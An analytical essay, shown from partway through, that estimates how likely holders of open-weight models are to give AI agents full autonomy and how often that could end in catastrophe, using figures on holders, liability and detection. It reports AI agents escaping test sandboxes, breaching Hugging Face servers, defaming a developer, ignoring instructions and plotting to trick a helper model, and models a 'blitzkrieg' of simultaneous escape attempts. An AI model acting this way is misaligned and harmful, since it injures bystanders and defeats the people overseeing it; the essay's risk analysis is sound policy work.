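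Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that just over 30% of them were in China. About 36% appeared in only one observation, while a stable group of about 23,000 produced roughly three-quarters of the activity. Home internet connections often change address, so the researchers may have counted some computers more than once.

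Just over 48% of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other software. If that share held among 300,000 holders of gpt-oss-120b, about 144,000 of them would have models ready to use tools. But advertising the ability means only that the software accepts requests to use tools. It doesn't show whether the owner has connected the model to anything important or checks what it does. A chatbot that can look up the weather would count the same as an agent with access to a company's payments.

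The servers are also too small to provide much evidence about the strongest models. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the recorded formats used 4 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, these models' weights take up 4 to 7 GB, less than a thirtieth of the size of the smallest version of Large 4. The study is good evidence that very many people run models themselves and that many are careless about security, but it doesn't show that they could run a dangerous agent.

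However, the number of people with their own models must be larger, because the scan missed everyone who kept Ollama's default setting or used other software. SentinelLABS also noted that strangers can use an open server without paying or identifying themselves, while its owner pays for the electricity. A few powerful open servers could serve many people who can't afford one.

### How a capability spreads to cheaper computers

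N for a trillion-parameter model would grow slowly if it depended only on better hardware. A graphics card with 16 GB of memory has about one thirty-third of what Large 4 needs at 4 bits. Even if the memory of such cards doubled every two years, it would take about ten years to reach the required amount.

Smaller models improve much faster than that. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models small enough to run on one high-end gaming card could match the best closed models from six to twelve months earlier. If an open model trails the best closed ones by four months, a model running on a gaming card could match it two to eight months after its release. Mistral hopes to release smaller models of its own, and Lautier reports that Pierre Stock of Mistral promised a family that includes a model for laptops.

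This estimate deserves some caution because Epoch AI compared test scores, and developers often train small models with those tests in mind. An agent that works for hours also needs memory beyond the weights to keep track of a long history. A small model might therefore match a large one at answering difficult questions long before it could run a business unsupervised equally well.

Even a delay of two or three years would matter for N. Given the cost, a reasonable guess is that a few thousand people would run Large 4 on their own or rented machines in its first months. Millions of people own gaming computers, so once a model of equal ability ran on those, the number of possible holders could grow a thousandfold, and the chance of at least one full grant would rise with it.

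A developer's count should therefore include more than the people who can run its model on the day of release. Publishing a large model's weights can also lead to capable small models sooner, because nobody can limit how many of the large model's answers other developers collect as training data.

### Classes of actor and the threshold for release

Tse and colleagues distinguish four classes of actor, which would have very different access to Large 4. The last column of the table shows how the hardware figures above apply to each class.

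| Class | Skills and resources | Access to Mistral Large 4 in its first months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | existing software, no changes to the weights | mostly through a host |
| Skilled developers | one machine and public tools for adapting a model | a compressed copy, or a rented machine for a short time |
| Professional teams | staff who can retrain a model and build agents around it | their own or rented servers |
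| Well-resourced actors | money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's | many copies at once |

The classes help predict how many holders there are and how much harm a full grant could do. Zhang's taxonomy is better suited to unusual cases because it rates each attribute separately. His example is a small group of extremists with little money or equipment but considerable expertise and plenty of time, which could be more dangerous than its budget suggests. But neither scheme estimates how many people belong to each class, so neither gives a value for N.

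Tse and colleagues use their four classes to argue that the threshold for judging a model too dangerous to release "may need to sit lower" for open weights. A release reaches all four classes at once, and holders can remove most safeguards, so the same ability is more likely to lead to misuse when the weights are public.

Under one proposal, developers would weigh four things together: where and how people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do at its most capable, and how well society can withstand the damage. A release would be unacceptable when the first three outweigh society's resilience.

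Tse and colleagues' argument for a lower threshold is weakest for the largest models. They acknowledge that running and adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. If only a few thousand holders can use a model, publishing its weights widens access much less than publishing those of a small model. The difference shrinks as cheaper computers become able to run models with the same abilities, and by then the developer can't take the weights back. It would be sensible to set the threshold by the number of people likely to have the ability within two or three years. That requires a forecast, and a developer keen to publish has an incentive to underestimate the number.

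Tse and colleagues also think that developers might be able to raise the threshold over time because outside researchers can scrutinize open models. The evidence for raising it will come mostly from models that turned out to be safe enough to release.

### Ways to reduce the number of holders

The most effective step is to keep the weights of the strongest models private. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. Developers would publish green-zone models, suspend the release of red-zone models, and restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models. A company might offer a yellow-zone model only as a service, or let approved users download the weights. The paper cites GLM-5.3, whose developer first let selected security partners test it under controlled conditions, then widened access, and finally published the weights.

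A staged release delays the growth of N but doesn't prevent it if the weights are eventually published. Limiting downloads to approved users could keep N at a few hundred for longer, provided none of them passes on a copy. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its Llama model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy online.

Anyone who wants to run Large 4 without buying expensive hardware has to rent several data-centre chips at once, which is an unusual request from an individual. The company renting them out could also ask who the customer is and what the chips are for, and cut off the machine if something went wrong. SentinelLABS notes that large cloud companies can already disable a customer's machine or cancel the passwords it uses, while nobody has comparable power over a computer in a private home. In its study, large cloud companies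 and home and telephone networks each accounted for 32% of the servers.

Identity checks would work better against malicious holders than careless ones. A careless shop owner who rents a server has nothing to hide and would pass. The check would still give the company her name and address, so it could warn her or shut down the machine if it noticed her agent attacking other people's computers. But companies that rent out machines don't usually monitor what their customers do on them, and many customers choose them partly for that reason.

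The sites that distribute weights could make similar checks. Tse and colleagues think these sites, together with the businesses that build services on open models, now hold most of the remaining means of control. A site could ask for proof of identity before allowing a download, but the first person to pass could share the files.

Developers may eventually be able to build the check into the weights. Some researchers are working on encrypted models that run only on a chip with an authorised key. In principle, a developer could then let anyone download a model but choose who could run it. Nobody has yet shown that this works for the largest models. It would also remove much of the appeal of open weights, because a company that can withhold the key has nearly as much power over its users as one that runs a closed service.

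### Why the limits may need to be global

A country that restricts open weights by itself can't do much about models from elsewhere. If American developers stopped publishing, people could still download Chinese or French models, and companies could move their AI work to a subsidiary in a country without the restrictions. To remove existing copies, governments would have to punish possession and search private computers. Decades of laws against film piracy have not stopped it, although films are much larger targets for enforcement because people want to share them widely.

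This is a strong objection to national limits on weights, but a weaker one to checks on computing power. Data-centre chips are expensive physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and running large numbers of them takes buildings and a great deal of electricity. If the countries with most of the world's data centres required checks, a holder avoiding the checks would have to rent from another country or buy the hardware, and either would cost more and take longer. Such an agreement would need far fewer governments than a worldwide ban on publishing weights, though it would probably need both the United States and China.

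A national limit could prevent many careless grants of autonomy but few malicious ones. Somebody who wants to cause a disaster will look for a foreign provider or an illegal copy, and may well find one. Careless people rarely go to that much trouble. If the strongest model in a shop owner's country were available only through a supervised service, she would probably use the service. The limit would not restrict careless people in other countries, and their agents could still do harm across borders.

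Checks on computing power would also become less useful over time, because they can cover most of the people who run a trillion-parameter model but not everyone with a gaming computer. If the same abilities reach gaming computers within a year, the checks give defenders about a year to prepare.

### Figures that would narrow the estimate

Several organisations already have some of the information needed to estimate how many holders can run a capable agent. Hugging Face could publish how many separate accounts and companies download each model, including its compressed versions, instead of total downloads. Companies that rent out data-centre chips could report how many customers use enough of them at once to run the largest open models, without looking at what those customers do. If there were only a few hundred such holders, checks would be fairly cheap and could be strict. If there were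 a hundred thousand, most of those checked would be ordinary businesses, and the few dangerous holders would be much harder to pick out.

Researchers could also repeat the scan by SentinelLABS and Censys, recording each model's size and, where its owner agreed, the tools connected to it. The owners who agreed would probably be more careful than the rest, but even a biased sample would help clarify what "configured to use tools" means in practice.

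The most useful test would measure how well agents work on ordinary hardware. Researchers could give the same long tasks to a large open-weight model, its 2-bit version and the best small models of the following two years. If the small models needed three years or more to catch up, N for dangerous agents would stay low for some time, and supporters of open release would have a good case for publishing large models while governments set up checks on computing power. If they caught up within a year, developers would have to judge each large release as if nearly every owner of a gaming computer would soon have an equally capable model.

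## What holders hand over and what they stand to gain

The probability that a given holder makes a full grant, p, is harder to estimate than the number of holders, because it depends on what people do with their own machines. The evidence comes from a few public experiments, users' comments and one company's records of its customers. People readily give agents autonomy and tools, and some also give them money. Most well-documented cases used closed models, so they show what people are willing to do rather than what holders of open weights have done.

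### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up Auto-GPT, a new and free scaffold, under the name ChaosGPT. The user gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* also lists spreading chaos and manipulating people among the goals. The user chose Auto-GPT's "continuous mode", in which the program keeps working without approval.

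Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) described a video of the run that the user had posted. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It tweeted to attract followers, then started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5 to research weapons further. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT produced a plan to trick the helper into ignoring its instructions, and when that failed it went back to searching Google. When Vice reported on the run, ChaosGPT had sent two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

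ChaosGPT failed mainly because the model was weak and had few tools. It could search, save files, start helper agents and tweet, but it had no money and no workable plan. According to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, it used OpenAI's official interface. OpenAI therefore held the weights and could have closed the account. Someone with open weights could have replaced the helper that refused with a model that never refuses.

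The user was filming the run, so ChaosGPT wasn't unsupervised either. But the run supports Dickson's prediction that people will try every possible use, since someone asked an AI to destroy humanity soon after a free scaffold made such requests easy. The video drew more than 119,000 views in a week, and the user may have only wanted attention.

### Autonomy

Anthropic has the best data on how much freedom people give an agent, but only for its own closed models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed a setting. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% among people who had used it for 750.

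Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, far short of leaving an agent alone for a fortnight.

The company also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the share with a person involved was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Claude made these judgements without seeing the rest of each customer's system, so the figures are rough.

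By August 2026, supervision looked even weaker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the requests they saw, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. In an experiment, a research vendor replaced one request per session with an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

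Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It therefore had an interest in the result, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. Neither fact easily explains why the testers grew less attentive as a session went on. A holder who approves every request may be supervising very little, so the line between a supervised agent and a full grant is less clear than the definition suggests.

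Anthropic could make its automated check the default because it runs the service. A holder of open weights who tires of approving requests can turn the requests off, and then has an automated check only if the scaffold provides one.

In February 2026, MJ Rathbun, an agent with this kind of freedom, published a defamatory article about Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. A few days later, the agent's anonymous operator came forward and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

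The operator had given the agent its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine, which protected his personal data but not Shambaugh. In Shambaugh's account, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator did not explain why he left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. A customer who spreads an agent's work across several services gains some of the privacy that a holder of open weights already has.

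### Tools

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free scaffold that works with closed models, DeepSeek's models and models on the user's own computer. OpenClaw can use local files, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), email, calendars and web accounts. It can also extend itself by installing other people's add-ons or changing its own code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reported that users had trusted such agents with smart-home devices and stock trades. By May 2026, five months after OpenClaw's first version, more than 360,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

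*Governance by Design* (2026) estimated from web traffic and downloads that OpenClaw had over 2 million monthly users. People had published more than 10,700 add-ons for it, and about 3,500 active ones remained after a clean-up. Anyone whose GitHub account was more than a week old could publish one, so a holder who installs an add-on gives some control to a stranger as well as to the model.

Users' comments show how casually some of them delegate to agents. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) includes comments from a user who ran OpenClaw as an assistant for the whole family. Another user found that anyone else using the same computer could read the agent's configuration file. A third wrote a rule requiring the agent to verify its claims, because it had reported that an untested feature worked. These people noticed the problems and wrote about them, so they are probably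 more careful than average.

Another of these users got tired of how quickly OpenClaw spent money on a paid service, and "switched to running everything locally with Ollama". He became a holder to save money, but the change also took his agent out of any provider's reach.

### Money

Money is the condition people have been slowest to grant. The best-known agent with a fortune, Truth Terminal, ran on open weights, but its owner, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the spending. He adapted a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and let it post on X, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal's wallet. An anonymous developer then created GOAT, a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts, which reached a value of $300 million, according to Horowitz and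 Andreessen's *Truth Terminal* (October 2024).

Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) reported that Ayrey admitted Truth Terminal was only partly autonomous and often relied on human discretion. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* reported that any withdrawal from the wallet needed approval from him and from a council. Ayrey had not given the agent full autonomy, but the case shows that an agent can receive money from a stranger, and more of it than most hobbyists would risk.

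An agent can't open a bank account in its own name. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that regulated finance requires checks on identity and money laundering, while anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet, and software can control it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, now offers Agentic Wallets, which *Governance by Design* describes as a way to give agents "controlled on-chain agency". Coinbase's x402 system lets software pay for web services with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar.

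Mistakes are much harder to fix with these payments than with card payments. Algithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the money, and that nobody can reverse a completed transaction. Public blockchains record every payment but not whether a person or an agent decided on it, so total payment volumes are a poor guide to how many agents can spend freely.

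Some developers have gone further and built agents that pay for their own computing. Conway Research's *Automaton* is a free scaffold that creates a wallet, asks its user for a name and a first instruction, and then runs in a loop. It can rent servers, register web addresses and change its own code. It switches to a cheaper model when its balance falls and stops when the balance reaches zero. Its rules forbid harm, fraud and spam, and take priority over its survival, but anyone can copy the code and delete them.

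Automaton's users can choose among three closed models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and one open model, Kimi K2.5. They reach all four through Conway's cloud service, so most are customers and Conway is the host. The service sells computing for stablecoins and requires no account or identity check, according to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, which added that nobody had yet verified whether it worked at a meaningful scale. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reported that Conway's founder, Sigil Wen, who has an obvious interest in a large number, claimed in February 2026 that thousands of agents were already running autonomously.

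Running such an agent is much easier than making it profitable. *OpenLife* (2026) gave six agents built on OpenClaw limited budgets and no assigned tasks, and shut each one down when its money ran out. According to a blog post under the name of one agent, sami (2026), it had $600 for thirty days and the instructions "Live freely". It woke every five minutes to look for tasks, which by its own account used 85% of its budget before it had done anything.

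Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that sami was the only one of the six agents to keep going, and that the researchers left them unsupervised. The claim about supervision is doubtful, since the researchers recorded the agents' sessions, spending and conversations. Results elsewhere were similar. Build or Die (2026), a platform for small agents that must cover their own costs, lists one that ran for 950 cycles without attracting a customer.

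Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that for an agent to fund itself, its expected revenue must at least cover the combined cost of running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model whose developer put its running cost at roughly a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. The $32 difference isn't a reliable estimate of profit, because the figures come from different systems and the $168 leaves out several of the other costs. In 2025 tests that Qu and colleagues cite, leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Models have improved a lot since, so an agent that falls just short of covering its costs today may soon cover them.

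### Estimates of p

In none of these cases did a holder of open weights clearly give an agent full autonomy. Ayrey had open weights but controlled the money, MJ Rathbun's operator used other companies' models, and the OpenLife researchers were watching. But the public hears mostly about agents that do something newsworthy or whose owners publicise them. Somebody running an agent at home with a local model and a small wallet would attract no attention unless the agent caused trouble.

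One way to estimate p is to multiply three shares. Suppose 20% of holders let an agent act without approval, 1 in 50 of those also lets it spend freely, and 1 in 20 of those also stops checking on it. Then p is 1 in 5,000. Anthropic's data give some support to the first share, although they count sessions with a closed model. The other two shares are guesses, and if both are ten times too high, p is 1 in 500,000. Each share has to be a share of the people left from the stage before, because someone who gives up one form of control is more likely to give up the next.

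As a rough check, if ten of OpenClaw's estimated 2 million users made a full grant in a year, p would be 1 in 200,000. The table applies the three values to the few thousand people who might run one of the largest open models in its first months and to the 300,000 who might hold a mid-sized one.

| p over a year | Chance of at least one full grant, 3,000 holders | Chance of at least one full grant, 300,000 holders |
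|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 45% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.6% | 45% |

The prediction that somebody will make a full grant is therefore fairly safe for models that run on modest hardware, but much less safe for the largest models in their first year. If agents started to make money reliably, p would rise as well, making the prediction safer.

### Reasons to give an agent a free hand

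Many people use agents to save money or labour. One OpenClaw user claimed to have taken four days to replace sales software that cost $3,900 a year. But a holder can get most of that benefit while still checking the agent's work now and then. The only added incentive to grant full autonomy is what the holder gains by dropping those last checks, which may be a few hours of work a month.

For a company, that remaining gain can be considerable. Anthropic reported that business customers using its automated check completed about 25% more pull requests (finished code changes) than those who didn't. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of customer that chooses automation, and Anthropic was promoting the feature. Its customer Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews the results in the morning. A competitor whose staff approve each step may feel pressure to stop requiring those approvals.

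Profit is a stronger motive for giving an agent money, and it can make a holder want less control over the agent. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform may earn more over time because no single provider can suspend it. They also describe a scheme in which each copy of an agent keeps its own wallet and passes some of its surplus to the developer, who profits while doing very little.

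Curiosity may matter just as much among hobbyists. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Personality self replicators* wrote that OpenClaw was very popular despite offering little benefit relative to its risks, because people are "fascinated by having a pet gremlin". MJ Rathbun and the OpenLife agents were experiments. People who run agents out of curiosity don't need them to make a profit, and supervision may even spoil the experiment, because they want to see what the agent does when left alone.

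Others are committed to autonomy as an ideal. Wen presents Conway as a contribution to safety, arguing that it is better to build autonomous AI in the open than in private. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that letting agents work for longer without human feedback is a step in the wrong direction. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents with independent wallets anonymously, as open-ended experiments. People committed to autonomy in this way are few, but fear of losing money won't deter them much.

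Running costs discourage some people, and an agent left running overnight can produce a surprisingly large bill. In early 2026, Bankless considered local models an unrealistic way for most hobbyists to avoid these bills, although at least one OpenClaw user had switched to one. Better small models will make the switch easier. A holder may also fear that the agent will lose the money. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that it empties a $5,000 account, the expected loss is $50. The holder can avoid nearly all of this loss by giving the agent a separate wallet with $200 in it, but that doesn't stop the agent from harming other people.

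### A $500 benefit and a $100 million accident

Suppose leaving her agent unsupervised for a year would save the shop owner $500 worth of time but carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 million of harm to other people. The expected harm to other people is $10,000, twenty times what she gains. But she has only $50,000 in assets, so a court could take no more than that. Her own expected loss is $5, which leaves her $495 better off if she lets the agent run unsupervised.

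Lawyers call someone in her position judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful, engage in risky activities too much, and buy too little insurance. The table shows how much a holder would need to own before liability changed the decision, assuming courts always identify whoever was responsible.

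| Holder's assets | Expected payment | Net gain from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5 | $495 |
| $1 million | $100 | $400 |
| $5 million | $500 | $0 |
| $20 million | $2,000 | −$1,500 |
| $100 million or more | $10,000 | −$9,500 |

Liability therefore restrains large companies but hardly affects hobbyists. Gong cites a 2024 survey in which 55% of AI uses at British financial firms involved some automated decisions, while only a small share were fully autonomous. Regulators also watch those firms closely, so the firms' assets only partly explain the small share. The chance of being caught matters as much as wealth. If courts identified only one holder in ten, the break-even point would rise from $5 million to $50 million, and liability would not deter someone they could never identify, however wealthy that person was.

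The example leaves out the harm bankruptcy does beyond the money lost, and criminal penalties, which don't depend on what a person owns. If the shop owner dreaded prison as much as losing $1 million, her expected loss would rise by about $100, which is still well below $500. Real people also don't calculate this way. Some would never accept a tiny chance of a catastrophe, but many would assume that a 1 in 10,000 accident won't happen to them. And liability doesn't deter a holder who wants to cause the harm.

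### Ways to lower p

The form of liability makes some difference to whether a holder gains by supervising her agent. Suppose supervision costs her $500 and halves the risk. If she must pay for every accident, supervision saves her money only if she owns more than $10 million. Under the negligence rule that Varian examined, she owes nothing for an accident if she supervised the agent, and the threshold falls to $5 million. Nearly everyone who runs an agent at home owns less than that.

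Lawmakers could also make people other than the holder liable. Qu and colleagues suggest keeping liability for people who materially enable or benefit from a self-funding agent, especially where they omit required safeguards. A company that rents out servers has far more to lose than the shop owner and could demand precautions from her, but not from people who use their own hardware. A volunteer who publishes a free scaffold may, like its users, have too little money to pay damages.

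Compulsory insurance would address the lack of assets. At a fair price, insuring the whole $100 million would cost $10,000 a year, and the shop owner would give up the idea. Insuring only $1 million would cost $100, so she would buy the cover and go ahead. The insurer could also charge less for taking care. If a spending limit and a daily check cut the chance of disaster to 1 in a million, full cover would cost $100, and she would have good reason to accept both precautions.

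Insurers have no record of such disasters to base prices on, and they may refuse to cover harm that would hit many customers at once. Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. Compulsory motor insurance works partly because cars have number plates and drive on public roads, but nobody can see an agent running in a spare room. An insurance requirement could therefore be enforced on registered businesses, and perhaps on customers of cloud companies, but not on an anonymous holder.

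Banks and other payment services can cap what an agent spends in a day, ask the owner to confirm unusual payments and freeze the account. A spending cap would help even if the shop owner never thought about risk, but it wouldn't prevent harm that costs almost nothing to cause, such as the article about Shambaugh.

A holder who pays in cryptocurrency can avoid the banks. Qu and colleagues propose that the law should allow authorities to freeze or seize an agent's funds, but they note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. The proposal works best when a company issues the currency. The companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address without knowing the owner's name. Conway's service takes stablecoins, so a freeze would reach some anonymous holders, though only after somebody had traced the harm to an address. Those holders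 could switch to a cryptocurrency with no issuer if they found a seller of computing that accepted it.

A scaffold's default settings reach even anonymous holders, because they come with the software. If OpenClaw limited spending and checked dangerous actions by default, many careless people would never turn these features off. Others would, judging by the Claude Code users who start a quarter of their sessions without permission checks. The defaults would not stop malicious holders, who can change the code.

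The combined effect depends on how many reckless holders these measures can reach. In the earlier example, 100 reckless holders each have a 5% chance of making a full grant in a year. If 80 of them use banks, cloud services or business accounts in their own names, and the measures stop nine in ten of those, 28 holders remain, including the 20 who are anonymous. The chance of at least one full grant falls from 99.4% to 76%, and the expected number of grants falls from 5 to 1.4.

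## Whether one careless holder is enough for a catastrophe

One careless holder can start an AI agent that nobody supervises, but most such agents would probably achieve very little, good or bad. The argument therefore needs a separate estimate of h, the chance that one full grant ends in catastrophe (called q in the earlier arithmetic). Nobody has measured h. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of what agents do without orders and how soon people notice, but most involved closed models, which their developers could switch off.

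### From a full grant to a catastrophe

The size of h depends on what counts as a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples. Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15% of the world's population, is far higher, so h is lower under it.

If holders grant full autonomy 1,000 times a year, and each grant independently has a chance h of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is 1 − (1 − h)^1,000.

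| h | 60 grants a year | 1,000 grants a year | 1,000 a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% | 63% | practically 100% |

If each holder had a 1 in 5,000 chance of making a full grant in a given year, the highest of the earlier guesses at p, 300,000 holders would make about 60 grants a year and 5 million would make about 1,000. Two people who are certain that somebody will make a full grant can still disagree widely about the danger, because one puts h at 1 in a million and the other at 1 in 1,000.

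h equals the chance that the agent seriously attempts something ruinous multiplied by the chance, s, that the attempt succeeds. A malicious holder orders the attempt, so for him h is roughly s. A careless holder's agent would have to make the attempt without being told to. If one careless grant in 100 led to such an attempt and one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, h would be 1 in 100,000.

The table treats the outcome of each grant as independent of the others. Real outcomes are linked, because holders run copies of the same model and people react to what earlier agents did.

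### Copies with the same disposition

Unmodified copies of a model have identical weights, so 1,000 grants are more like 1,000 trials of one model than one trial each of 1,000 different models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous when unsupervised. If it is dangerous, each full grant has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in catastrophe, and if it isn't, no grant does any harm. On average h is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over n grants becomes 0.1 × (1 − 0.99^n).

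| Full grants | Independent outcomes | Shared disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 10% |

The total probability of a catastrophe never rises above 10%, however many people hold the model, because there is a 90% chance that the model is harmless in everyone's hands. If the model is dangerous, though, 1,000 grants of full autonomy would produce about ten catastrophes.

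This ceiling applies to one model. If ten models each had an independent 10% chance of being dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was. Developers use similar methods and data, so the chances probably aren't independent. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that different models tend to fail in similar ways, and that instructions which defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. The chance that at least one of the ten is dangerous should therefore lie between 10% and 65%.

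Shared dispositions also let people learn from harmless grants. If 300 grants of full autonomy to the model in the example passed without a catastrophe, the chance that it was dangerous would fall from 10% to about 0.5%. But people would have to know about the grants, and most holders don't announce them. A dangerous model that behaved well until it had a good opportunity, as Carlsmith fears, would also pass this test.

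Holders can push the risk above the ceiling by altering their copies. If all 1,000 retrained the model and each new version had its own 10% chance of being dangerous, the total risk would return to 63%. If only 100 did, it would be about 19%. The ceiling hardly matters for malicious holders, who need only an obedient model.

Attackers can easily get open-weight models to obey them. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers 25 hacking operations that ran on the open-weight models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4, as described by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attackers mostly relied on the scaffold's written instructions, and neither model refused. But making a model more obedient to an attacker doesn't necessarily make it more likely to turn on its holder, so this is better evidence about malicious holders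 than careless ones.

There is some evidence that current open models cross boundaries by themselves. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security research firm Irregular. In separate simulations, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites.

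In AISI tests in July 2026, advanced agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. AISI found no resulting harm. It had allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards, so the 8% isn't a failure rate for ordinary products. The test conditions may be closer to those of a grant of full autonomy, since a holder of open weights has no provider's safeguards. Because more than nine in ten runs involved no unauthorised action, a bad disposition can go unnoticed in the first few grants and still cause trouble in the next hundred.

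### Failed attempts and the reaction to them

*Safety Cases* calls the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n "naive" when applied to a company that runs many AI systems, partly because developers see failed attempts and react to them. If a company catches a system trying to copy its weights to an outside computer, it will watch all similar systems more closely.

Clymer and colleagues work through a strict version of this, in which the developer withdraws every system after the first clear attempt it catches. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before anyone catches one. Let c be the chance that an attempt fails and prompts an effective response. The remaining attempts, a share of 1 − s − c, fail without changing anything, so the next attempt faces the same odds. The chance that a success comes first is the sum

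s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s/(s + c)

The table takes s to be 1 in 1,000 and varies c.

| c | First 1,000 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 43% | 50% |
| 0 | 63% | 100% |

If people catch only one attempt in ten and respond effectively, the total risk of catastrophe is about 1%, even if reckless holders keep trying forever. The number of holders barely affects this total, which is a serious objection to the idea that the least careful holder sets the risk for everyone. The result is much less comforting if the chance of catching an attempt (c) is as low as the chance that it succeeds (s), because the total risk is then about 50%.

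The total for careless holders is lower still if every copy of the model shares the same disposition. If there is a 10% chance that the model makes ruinous attempts at all, the 1% becomes 0.1% and the 50% becomes 5%.

Clymer and colleagues warn that attempts aren't really independent here either, because a system that fails without being caught may learn how the defences work and do better next time. They propose giving the system some practice attempts before measuring s. With open weights, the people who hold them can learn too, and a holder who improves a scaffold can publish it.

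The formula also assumes that people respond to each attempt before the next one comes. If 100 attempts happened at once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 9.5%, even if people caught all the others within the hour. Clymer and colleagues call this strategy a "blitzkrieg" and describe how a harmful instruction could spread from one AI system to another until many misbehave together. With open models, attempts could also coincide simply because thousands of holders may install the same new version in the week it appears.

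### How soon people noticed in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a good test of c. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) recounts that, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that an internal research prototype did most of this, with some help from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

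Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. OpenAI, which operated the agent, noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it with the announcement, and disclosed its own part two days later. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it had "detected and dissected it largely with AI of our own". The attack reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

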